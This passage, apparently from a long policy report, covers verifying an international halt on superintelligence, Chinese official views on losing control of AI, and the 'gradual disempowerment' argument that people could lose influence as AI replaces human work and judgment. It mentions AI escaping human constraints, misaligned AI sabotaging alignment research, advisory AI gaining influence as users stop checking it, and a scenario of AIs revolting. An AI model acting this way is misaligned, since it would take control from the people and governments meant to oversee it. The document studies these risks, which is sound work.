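Critics of a halt doubt that anyone could check compliance. Katzke and Futerman take this objection seriously and draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat may also expose secrets that would help an attacker. In later work with Tristan Volpe, Vaynman found that agreements have the best chance when a weapon looks different from civilian goods and isn't part of the wider economy.

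Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests. They think a superintelligence project would pass them, because satellites could see the enormous datacenters it would need, and no economy can depend on a machine that doesn't exist yet. But companies also use such datacenters to train the models they sell, and each new model may be a step toward superintelligence, so an inspector could not easily tell a commercial project from a forbidden one. The MIRI draft avoids this difficulty by banning all large training runs, which makes violations clearer but requires countries to give up much more.

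Katzke and Futerman concede that controlling AI development would become harder if developers could spread a training run over many sites or needed far fewer chips. Scher and colleagues list secret government projects among the main ways their proposed agreement could fail.

Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be close to perfect, because a state that fears a race will cheat only if it expects its rival to cheat. Hendrycks and colleagues would get the first inspections by threatening sabotage, whereas Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building and openness and add stricter measures in stages. Scher and colleagues do not count on goodwill, and want many sources of information so that a state that cheats would have to fool all of them.

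### Military temptation

Even if both countries halted and inspections worked fairly well, one might be tempted to start a small secret project, because it could gain a decisive advantage while the other side was stopped. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rational leader would not do this, since the project could still escape control and a rival that discovered it might attack. They expect the prospect of war to be enough to enforce the halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, was less confident of this when he wrote in *TIME* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike.

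The MIRI draft would let people go on using existing AI, so the chips would still exist, and a country that abandoned the agreement might be able to build superintelligence quickly. If the coalition destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everybody would lose the AI services they already had. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on inspections and willingness to enforce the rules. They acknowledge that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

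Neither reply works on a leader who is sure they can control the result, so a halt depends on persuading leaders as well as inspecting datacenters.

### Who supports a halt

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is unusual, and neither Aschenbrenner nor the advocates of MAIM set it. It means that engineers would need the public's consent to build a superintelligence even if they could control it.

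The Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015 signatures on the statement. Early signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*. Signers interpret the statement differently. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, as The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* reports. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed.

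*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose supporters include the American Federation of Teachers and several religious groups, repeats the demand. In July 2026 more than 1,200 people inside the AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, asked for something weaker, US government support for an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Nolan notes that they did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told her that no company could credibly do so alone, because less cautious rivals would gain an advantage.

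Governments have done less. In September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI the next day. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson had written in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that he saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. Trump and President Xi Jinping did agree in September to start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, according to Ifeng's *China Fits AI with a "Safety Valve"* (2026). These steps could help in an emergency, but they don't limit anyone's research.

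### What Chinese official texts say about losing control

A halt requires China's agreement, and the situation is a trust dilemma only if Chinese leaders fear losing control of their own AI. Three official texts give some evidence of their views.

In September 2025 two bodies under China's internet regulator released the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, with help from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as guidance without legal force. The framework's principles for trustworthy AI begin with human control, and it calls for people to "retain the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. For extreme situations it suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called the emphasis on human control a "major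 leap" and linked it to national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025).

The framework also covers slower changes, including an expected fall in demand for traditional labor and the risk that reliance on AI could weaken people's ability to learn and create independently. But giving a human the final say is a weak safeguard against such changes. The welfare agency could satisfy the rule by having an official approve every refusal, even if the official no longer understood the reasons.

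The strongest language appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that humans did not expect, and that the result could even threaten human survival. This warning is one sentence in a long essay that also covers deepfakes, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in an extract, Qiushi's *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

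Qing Yuan wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI "always under human control", along with safety limits that nobody may cross. Qing Yuan does not call for a halt, wants governments to leave industry room to experiment, and objects to export controls and to exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations. The MIRI draft, by contrast, uses export controls against countries that stay out and begins with a council of two. Qing Yuan would build trust by first cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. This is compatible with the first stage of the MIRI plan, but involves far less than letting American inspectors into Chinese datacenters.

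On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law and on safety standards covering AI systems from development to use. Caixin's *China to Speed Up Basic and Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) notes that China still has no single national AI law. According to the fullest account of Wang's remarks, Zhou's *How to Respond to the Risk of AI Replacing Jobs?* (2026), companies would have to disclose risks and report security incidents, but would also get transition periods and "sandboxes" in which to try new products under supervision. Wang discussed unemployment, discrimination and emotional dependence on AI, but not superintelligence. At the same briefing, he called AI safety a global problem and proposed joint standards and shared warnings, according to Sina Finance's *AI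 Safety Challenges Require All Countries to Act Together* (2026).

### What "controllable" means

Chinese officials often say that AI must be *anquan kekong*, "safe and controllable". Xi used the phrase in a July 2026 speech that Qing Yuan quotes. The phrase is older than the current fear of runaway AI. China's National Security Law of 2015 applied it to core information technology and infrastructure, where it partly meant that foreign suppliers and spies could not interfere with them.

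With AI, the phrase covers both operators' control over a system and the party's authority over what the system does. A power company's AI that kept running after being switched off would be out of control, and so would a chatbot that discussed a banned political subject, even if its user had asked it to. Sheehan and Singer write that the party fears AI could escape human "and therefore the party's" control. They say the main purpose of China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Officials could therefore use the same circuit breaker that lets engineers stop a dangerous system to stop one that was merely inconvenient.

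The planning agency gives the public a role in governing AI, but for ordinary people that role is mainly to learn about AI's ethics and risks. Wang also promised to protect their rights against discrimination, deepfakes and leaks of private data. He did not propose giving them a say in whether the state should build or use a particular system.

### How far the texts guide policy

Sheehan and Singer, who study Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think the framework is mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. It came out at a domestic cybersecurity event, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting the following week. The first version led to a draft plan for technical standards within four months, and some of the resulting standards, on labeling AI-generated content, are already in effect. Sheehan and Singer still think Beijing gives development more weight than risk,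 in both its statements and its actions.

Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, sees both a domestic and a foreign purpose in the framework. In a Chinese explanation of it, which Sheehan and Singer cite, he welcomed the framework for bringing existential risks into policy. He told China Daily that it showed China's openness and its alignment with international norms.

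Others are more skeptical. Tsinghua CISS, a security research center in Beijing, published a commentary that describes what countries say about AI risk as strategic positioning. According to the commentary, China calls AI safety a "global public good" partly to challenge Western dominance of the subject. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated an earlier Chinese standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and doubted that regulators could enforce its stricter parts in such a competitive industry.

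The record on content labeling supports Sheehan and Singer's view that such texts can become rules, but labeling puts little burden on companies and serves the party's existing interest in controlling information. A limit on training would burden Chinese companies much more. Katzke and Futerman count public statements as a weak form of commitment, since a government that breaks its word loses only some credibility. The promised AI law will be better evidence, especially if it lets a regulator stop a Chinese company's most advanced training run because nobody can show that the resulting model would stay under control.

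## The case that people could lose influence without an AI revolt

An international halt would stop companies from building AI that nobody can control, but the MIRI draft would leave existing models in use. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud think AI could cause people to lose control of their future even if every system does what its owner wants. They made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025 and presented a version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. They are concerned with human influence, the power of people in general, not only rulers or owners, to shape the institutions they live under. People would lose it as AI replaced human work and judgment in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power.

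### Why institutions serve people

Economies and governments do a lot of harm, but over the long run they have helped people become richer, more numerous and longer-lived. Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons: people have explicit controls, such as votes and purchases, and institutions need people. A company needs workers, a treasury needs taxpayers and an army needs soldiers. Implicit alignment is the tendency to serve people that results from this need. An employer who never thinks about workers' welfare still has to pay them enough to keep them. Implicit alignment is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

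AI could remove the need for people. Once a machine does a job better and more cheaply, an employer who keeps a human in it falls behind competitors. Institutions then have less incentive to serve people, even if nobody intends this. People keep explicit controls such as strikes and boycotts, but a strike has little effect when nobody needs the workers, and a boycott costs a company little when the people boycotting have no wages to spend. Institutions also already reward some things that are bad for people, such as addictive entertainment, and AI may pursue those rewards more ruthlessly than human employees do.

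People could lose influence even if no AI lies or seeks power. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes how this might happen. A bank's AI trading system outperforms human traders, and a politician wins elections with the help of an AI adviser. The first people to adopt AI gain power, so their rivals adopt it too. Later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board has a good reason to defer to the AI next time. Hendrycks and colleagues call a similar growth in dependence "erosion of control". Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions would also lose their reason to care about people.

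### The economy and culture

People influence the economy as workers, consumers and investors. Most households live mainly on wages, so companies compete to make what wage earners want. If AI does the work, that money goes elsewhere, and companies make what its new recipients want. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of lost influence. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but make few of the decisions that matter. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

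The collapse of wages depends on assuming a limit to how complex tasks can be. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the paper's only chart to a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which sorts economic tasks by complexity. The chart shows the case with a limit, in which AI eventually masters every task and labor's share of income collapses. If there is no limit, people can keep moving to harder tasks and hold on to their share, at least at first. Assuming a limit seems right for superintelligence, which would leave people few harder tasks to move to, but it is less obviously right for the AI of the next few years.

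Culture also depends on people. Ideas and habits spread from person to person, and those that ruined a community have tended to die out with it. Culture has therefore had to keep people alive and productive, but it no longer has to once AI does the work. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help small groups seize power, calls this a great point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though he criticizes much of the *Gradual Disempowerment* paper. AI systems could also write most of the songs and news, and keep many people company. An idea could then spread widely even if it was very bad for the humans who believed it.

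### The state

Governments could help defend against this by taxing and regulating AI companies. But a state serves its people partly because it needs them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce that need in several ways.

Taxes are the simplest case. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits, rather than its citizens' labor, has little incentive to ensure that they are represented. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, makes a similar argument. Its title alludes to the "resource curse" of oil-rich countries.

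States also need officials, who can object to an order, leak it or quietly make an exception. AI can process applications and draft laws faster and more consistently than they can. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to keep formal power to decide while asking AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and "what the law even is". Human judgment might then start to look like "an inefficiency or security risk to be minimized".

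The security services may matter most. Aschenbrenner feared a dictator with AI soldiers that never refuse an order, but an elected government could buy drones and automated surveillance for ordinary reasons, such as reducing crime or sparing soldiers' lives. If rulers no longer had to worry that the police might refuse to fire on a crowd, they would have less reason to compromise with protesters. AI would also give states far more influence over what people believe and do. Kulveit and colleagues think this could make it harder for citizens to organize, just when the state had less reason to listen to them.

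Competition makes it hard to stop replacing people with AI. A state that keeps people in its offices and army for the sake of democracy may end up poorer and weaker than a neighbor that doesn't. The same pressure exists within a state, where the agency that automates gets better results for its budget and the party with the best AI advisers wins. A government can therefore keep automating even when it understands the danger. On this view, winning the race to superintelligence could leave the winner's own citizens with less influence than before.

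### How each failure blocks the repair of the others

Societies have often used one institution to correct another. If companies stopped needing workers, for example, voters could ask the state to tax the companies and share out the money. If the state stopped responding to voters, journalists and protest movements could put pressure on it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken all of these institutions at the same time.

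A company that profits from replacing people has money to lobby and shape public opinion. People who spend their days with AI companions may come to see being replaced as normal, or even admirable. A government that relies on the company's taxes has reason to protect it. Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse.

Davidson pointed out that such a loop could also run the other way. The three domains start out working fairly well, so each might keep the others working well. One of the paper's authors replied that he saw no guarantee of this and worried most about the spread of the idea that people should hand power to AI as quickly as possible. The loop strengthens whichever change comes first, so the argument depends on competition pushing people out to begin with.

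The loss of influence could also become permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing influence with no realistic way to regain it, and notes that people might remain numerous and prosperous throughout. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points to the same obstacles to regaining influence as Hendrycks and colleagues: lost skills and the cost of removing AI. He adds that the AI systems in control would have to agree to give up that control. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could even end in extinction, because people need a lot of land and energy to flourish and might no longer be able to claim them.

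### A ministry automates itself

Suppose a dry country has a water ministry that decides each month how much farms, towns and power stations may take from the reservoirs. Its two hundred analysts forecast rainfall and demand. The ministry buys an AI system that halves forecasting errors, and fewer towns run short of water. The ministry stops replacing analysts who retire.

In the fourth year, the AI begins to draft the monthly plans. The minister used to get a thick file full of the analysts' disagreements and now gets three clear options, each better than anything the old staff wrote. None of them involves buying back water rights from the largest farms, because earlier ministers always rejected that, and nobody notices that it is no longer offered.

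In the seventh year the ministry lets the AI change the allocations every hour, because the weather and electricity prices change faster than any committee can respond. Officials can still override it. At first they override one decision in twenty, but a review finds that most of these overrides made things worse, and after a few years officials have almost stopped using them.

Then a new government wins an election on a promise to put small farms first. When the minister gives the order, the AI warns that two cities will probably run out of water in August. None of the remaining officials has ever made a plan, so they can't tell whether the warning is right. Training people to do the old work again would take years, and shortages would be worse in the meantime, so the minister drops the promise.

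The voters couldn't change the policy by electing a new government, even though the AI answered honestly and every step improved the service. The minister may have been right to give way, but nobody in the country can tell.

Several formal models describe parts of this process. MIT summarizes one in which people's efforts to learn add to a common stock of knowledge. Accurate AI advice makes that effort less worthwhile, and below a critical threshold the stock declines. The water ministry, for example, would have kept more of its expertise with a less accurate system. In this model, moderately accurate AI can leave society better off, but very accurate AI does net harm.

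*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) finds that keeping a "human in the loop" is unstable, partly because people learn to check expert work by doing the junior work that AI takes over. Without ways to verify AI's work and hold somebody liable for it, the market drifts toward a "Hollow Economy" with enormous measured output and little human control. Practice on AI simulations is one of several forces the paper identifies that could prevent this. Young officials might learn to manage a drought on a simulator, as pilots learn to handle engine failure. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an outcome like the ministry's, where officials keep their formal authority after losing the expertise to use it.

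*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions, to model three ways people can lose power. All three happened at the ministry. People can stop taking part in the decision, as the analysts did. AI can control the agenda, as it did when it chose the minister's three options. Finally, AI can become one of the deciders.

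The model counts "decisive coalitions", groups whose members can settle a question if they agree, whatever the others want. On a committee of five that votes by majority, any three members are enough for a decisive coalition, and there are ten such trios. If AI systems take two of the seats, the humans can still outvote them, but only one of the ten trios is entirely human. If AI systems take a third seat, the humans can't decide anything without an AI's vote, although they still have 40% of the seats. So even when members are replaced gradually, a single replacement can end the humans' power to decide things on their own.

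Moon and Boudreaux's model ends with one small coalition deciding everything. Boudreaux imagines AI in that position, but the mathematics would apply equally well to a small group of human rulers. Such models show how people could lose influence but don't estimate how likely that is.

### Would well-aligned AI warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised the most obvious objection in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong. Suppose engineers learn to align each AI with the person it serves, at little extra cost. People could then ask their AI where a new arrangement would lead, and they would reject it if the AI predicted that they would lose all their power. Self-interest would be enough, without any cooperation, because shareholders, board members and heads of government want to keep their power.

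The paper did not address this objection directly, and one of its authors called it a good one. Duvenaud concedes that an AI aligned with one person or organization would eventually start working on the problem for them. But he answers that even perfectly loyal representatives may be unable to solve problems that require everyone to act together. For example, the owner of a shipping company may learn from her AI that automation is reducing everyone's influence, but if she alone keeps her human managers, she will only lose her customers.

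Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which says that an AI that satisfies people's preferences doesn't supply wisdom they lack. In his hypothetical example, American officials have AI assistants early in the Covid pandemic, when rules hinder testing. Half ask how to get people tested, and the other half ask how to follow the letter of the law and avoid embarrassment. All of them get what they asked for, and testing may well remain illegal.

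Kulveit asked whose AI would give the advice. He imagined a government AI that tells its user the country is gradually losing control and needs massive reform. The AI then explains that its overseers forbid it to help, and offers mental health advice instead.

Relying on AI for warnings may itself shift power to AI. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a system that can only talk. The system gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it, and its own answers determine how quickly that happens. A test at launch may show that no single answer could do much harm, but an answer can do more harm as the user comes to trust the system. The water ministry's officials had good reason to stop overriding their AI, and they did so in much the same way.

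Greenblatt's objection is strongest for people who can act on a warning alone, such as a president or a majority shareholder. It is weaker for the owner of the shipping company, and weaker still for people who own nothing.

### Who would own the machines?

Davidson finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People may stop earning wages, but some of them will still own the companies, the datacenters and the land, and AI could invest on their behalf. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. Even if AI systems earn wages, people can easily copy them, and competition could push their pay down to the cost of running them. The AI systems would then have nothing to save, and if anything was left, governments could tax it.

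Kulveit replied that owners may have trouble keeping their share of a radically changing economy. The state enforces property rights and taxes, so people would depend on its goodwill. According to another reply, this would be riskier than today because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. At the time, most people in the United States and Canada also had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A critic answered that such investment rules would restrict AI systems at least as much, so the likely winners were the few people with access to these investments.

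Davidson also expected people with money to keep control of culture, because they would decide what to pay for. Kulveit objected that culture shapes what people want. Anonymous social media accounts run by people with almost no money already influence some of the richest people in the world.

The argument about ownership is a strong objection to the claim that all humans would lose power, but it offers most people little reassurance. Davidson agrees that the trends he describes point to a great concentration of wealth, and he finds the paper's mechanisms much more convincing as an explanation of how most people could lose power while a few owners and officials kept it.

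### Does the outcome need misaligned AI after all?

Davidson concludes that the persuasive versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that engineers solving alignment and every human still losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems doing research at over a hundred times human speed would either fix the problem or, if they were misaligned enough, sabotage the work, which would be the familiar danger of an AI revolt.

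The two sides partly mean different things by alignment. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if it does what its developer wants and approves, and he thinks people could lose their influence to such AI. He agrees that alignment would prevent this if it meant carrying out what humanity would want on careful reflection.

He also asks who a government's AI would be aligned with. If it serves the state as an institution, the people at the top may end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become something close to a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders who saw this coming wouldn't change the AI's goals. Kulveit thinks leaders have less freedom than that, because people nominally in charge of a large organization often serve it more than they control it. His example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which collects British taxes in the name of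 a king who now has almost no say in them.

Another participant noticed that the example is weak because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I and drove out James II. Later monarchs gave way peacefully partly because they remembered this, so the history also fits a scenario in which AIs revolt, the first few governments resist, and the rest don't.

Another critic wanted a concrete story, with plausible steps, that ended with AI rather than shareholders or dictators in control. Davidson tried to write one, in which some twenty AI companies and several power blocs compete. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, and companies gradually stop offering models that give accurate but unwelcome forecasts. People adopt beliefs that justify what they are doing, including the belief that AI deserves to inherit the world. The few who resist invest less in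 AI and own a smaller share of the economy every year. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects.

A participant in the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* thought corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people understand and correct it, would solve the problem. A corrigible water system might have required the ministry to keep trained staff. But that system would have cost more, and a ministry with a tight budget could have bought a different one.

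Handing over control could also be good. Davidson thinks aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than people, and that refusing to give it control could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours accepts that some versions of a handover might look like a utopia, and worries mainly that people could hand over control by accident, in a way few would endorse. For the water ministry, the question is whether anyone asked voters if they wanted officials to lose the ability to take back control.

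### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences thinks the argument leaves out politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the paper traces only the feedback that makes things worse. He says the society it describes slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue about new technologies and organize against them. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, who says that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička expects the prospect of very advanced AI to cause upheaval before the AI exists, which he calls a "social singularity".

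He has a point, since the unions and churches behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration are already organizing. Kulveit and colleagues can accept this, because they argue that objecting will achieve less as employers and governments come to need people less. If both sides are right, opposition is most likely to succeed early, while strikes are still disruptive. Upheaval could also speed up the loss of influence if frightened governments responded with automated surveillance.

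*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, proposes letting AI agents do business through a special kind of company with a human owner. In response to the worry about disempowerment, it says that AI will become a larger part of the economy anyway, and it relies on politics for most of the protection. People would still have votes and regulators, but these may not be enough, since the citizens of the water ministry's country also had both when they elected their new government.

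### Proposed remedies

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. They suggest four directions for work.

They would begin by measuring how much influence people and AI each have over the economy, culture and politics. RAND is developing "agency audits" to estimate how each new model would affect human decision-making, and Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI and how much time they have to decide. At the water ministry, the fall in overrides would have been obvious but ambiguous, since officials also override an AI less when it is usually right. Moon and Boudreaux propose a more direct test, in which organizations check whether they could still restore human decision-making. The ministry, for example, could have run its reservoirs without the AI for one week a year.

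Governments could also limit AI's influence by requiring human oversight or taxing AI. Moon and Boudreaux want them to consider requiring a minimum number of humans in decisions about democratic government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) recommends that governments tax AI use before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. Acting early makes sense, but the tax would make the state depend on AI for its revenue, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Hendrycks and colleagues propose giving each citizen a key to some of the country's computing power, which handles this problem better because the income would not have to pass through the treasury.

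Strengthening human institutions would mean stronger democratic procedures, AI that people can understand, and AI delegates that represent ordinary people and can compete with other AI systems. Greenblatt (2025), in *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, would require AI developers to give outside firms enough access to adapt their models to different users' interests, without having to publish the weights. The small farmers could then have hired a firm to adapt the ministry's own model to argue their side and look for the option that had disappeared.

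The last direction is research on aligning whole systems of people, institutions and AI, which Kulveit and colleagues call "ecosystem alignment". As one technical part of this, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) measures people's power by how wide a range of goals they could achieve, and designs AI agents to increase that power gently. An agent like this might preserve abilities that people weren't using, such as planning a reservoir by hand, but somebody would still have to choose to install the agent.

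A co-author described in the LessWrong discussion what could go wrong without such work. A government deploys an AI slightly more capable than people. Some officials want its instructions to put world peace first, others want national interests first, and the instructions end up a confused mix of both. Rival factions keep competing to edit them until the AI mainly serves the growth of one faction and everyone else is permanently marginalized.

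## Does a state that controls its AI still answer to its people?

Security strategies usually treat a country as a single actor and its survival as a measure of its people's safety. This is a reasonable simplification when the threat is a foreign army, but it fails if a government can prosper while its citizens lose their influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could cause this, because a state that no longer needs people's work, taxes or military service has less reason to listen to them.

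No country yet relies on AI in place of its people, so the nearest evidence comes from oil states, which needed unusually little from their people, and from countries fighting wars with conscript armies, which needed more than usual.

### Oil money and democracy

A government funded by oil has less need to tax its citizens, and many political scientists suspect that this makes it less accountable. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the idea with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He used each country's oil exports, as a share of GDP, to predict its score on a ten-point democracy scale five years later. He controlled for income, religion, the country's earlier score and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He estimated that being as dependent on oil as Nigeria or Kuwait would lower a state's score by 1.5 points, and that equal dependence on other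 minerals would lower it by 2.1. Exports of food and other crops did not lower the score. Farms employ far more people than oil fields do, so this result fits the idea that governments respond to people whose labor they need.

Ross also looked for the reason oil had this effect. Countries that relied more on taxing income, profits and purchases were more democratic, but controlling for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces, though they did not have more soldiers. Oil reduced democracy most in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score by 0.93 points if income was $800 a head, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

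Ross's evidence has a serious weakness. Comparisons between countries can mislead, because Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Ross reports in a footnote that when he used fixed effects, which essentially compares each country with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) made this kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and found no sign that resource wealth harmed democracy. It also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. As resource income rose, democracy seemed to suffer in eight of them and benefit in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

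*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalized the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries between 1940 and 1980, but at less than half the rate after 1980.

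This result holds under fixed effects, but its size is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984.

Oil money probably helps dictators stay in power once the state itself collects it. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) also found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer. But Andersen and Ross cite other studies in which oil has no average effect on existing democracies.

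If AI works the same way, it matters a great deal whether the profits go to companies or directly to the government. Aschenbrenner's Project, which would put superintelligence under a government chain of command, resembles the nationalizations of the 1970s more than the private industry that came before them.

### Soldiers and the vote

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, asked whether governments gave men the vote when they needed them to fight. Their data covered 1,371 country-years since the Napoleonic Wars in which some men still lacked the vote, and included 47 extensions of the vote to poorer men. Without conscription, the chance of an extension in any year was about 1.5%, in war or peace. With conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

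Conscription did not have this effect on votes for women, whom these countries rarely drafted. It looks as if governments gave men the vote, but little else, in return for military service when they needed it most. Conscription did not make a country more likely to become a full democracy, with fair elections and a government that answers to voters or a legislature.

Governments may have extended the vote out of fear as well as need. Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied European countries between 1820 and 1938 and found robust evidence that governments did so when revolutionary events in neighboring countries made a revolution at home seem more likely. They also found some evidence that war led governments to extend the vote.

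Soldiers in mass armies may have gained economically too. Scheve and Stasavage argue in *The Conscription of Wealth* that people who had fought, or whose sons had, demanded that the rich bear more of the cost of war. According to *Taxation as Compensation*, The New Rambler's review of their later book, they think such arguments about fairness explain taxes on the rich better than governments' need for money does. Dorr and Shin's *War, inequality, and taxation* (2020) used data from up to 18 countries and found that mass warfare raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

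The great powers have since stopped needing such large armies. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. They argue that the railroad made mass armies possible and that precise long-range weapons later made them less desirable. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and no group lost the vote as a result. This is encouraging evidence that people can keep a right after the need that helped them win it has gone, but the government still needed Americans as workers and taxpayers.

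### How far the history applies to AI

AI may weaken rulers' accountability to their people more than oil wealth has. Rulers who lived on oil money still needed people to guard the palace, run the ministries and serve in the army, and AI could replace those people too. A government with automated surveillance and drones would also have less to fear from revolution.

On the other hand, oil did most of its harm in countries that were poor, undemocratic or both. Many of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which is rich and has held elections for over two centuries. In China, however, AI revenue would help the Communist Party stay in power if it works like oil revenue.

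No established democracy has ever stopped needing its people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers all at once, so none of these studies could observe what happens when one does. They make it plausible that people gain influence when a state needs them, but they can't show how much influence people would keep if the state no longer needed them.

### When wages supply a tenth of the revenue

Tax figures give a rough idea of how much governments depend on workers today. In the average OECD country in 2023, social security contributions supplied 25.5% of tax revenue and personal income tax another 23.7%, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025*. Wages accounted for more than half of income tax revenue in all 29 countries that reported the split. If all social security contributions count as taxes on labor, such taxes supply 37% to 49% of tax revenue.

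This dependence shows little sign of weakening. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax that came from wages fell in two-thirds of the 29 countries, but income tax on wages grew relative to GDP in 18 of them. According to the OECD, taxes on labor drove revenue to a record high in 2024.

Suppose a country collects $100 billion a year in taxes, including $43 billion from labor, and half its workers strike for a month. The treasury loses about $1.8 billion in taxes on labor. It also loses sales and company taxes, because many shops and factories close.

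Now suppose AI does most of the work, and taxes on labor supply only $10 billion of the treasury's $100 billion in annual revenue. The same strike costs the treasury about $400 million, or 0.4% of that revenue, and the automated factories keep running.

This can happen without anyone becoming poorer. If workers kept paying $43 billion in taxes while taxes on AI profits raised total revenue to $430 billion, labor's share would also fall to a tenth, and the strike would again cost 0.4% of revenue. The government would have much less to fear from a strike, even if wages and public services were better than ever.

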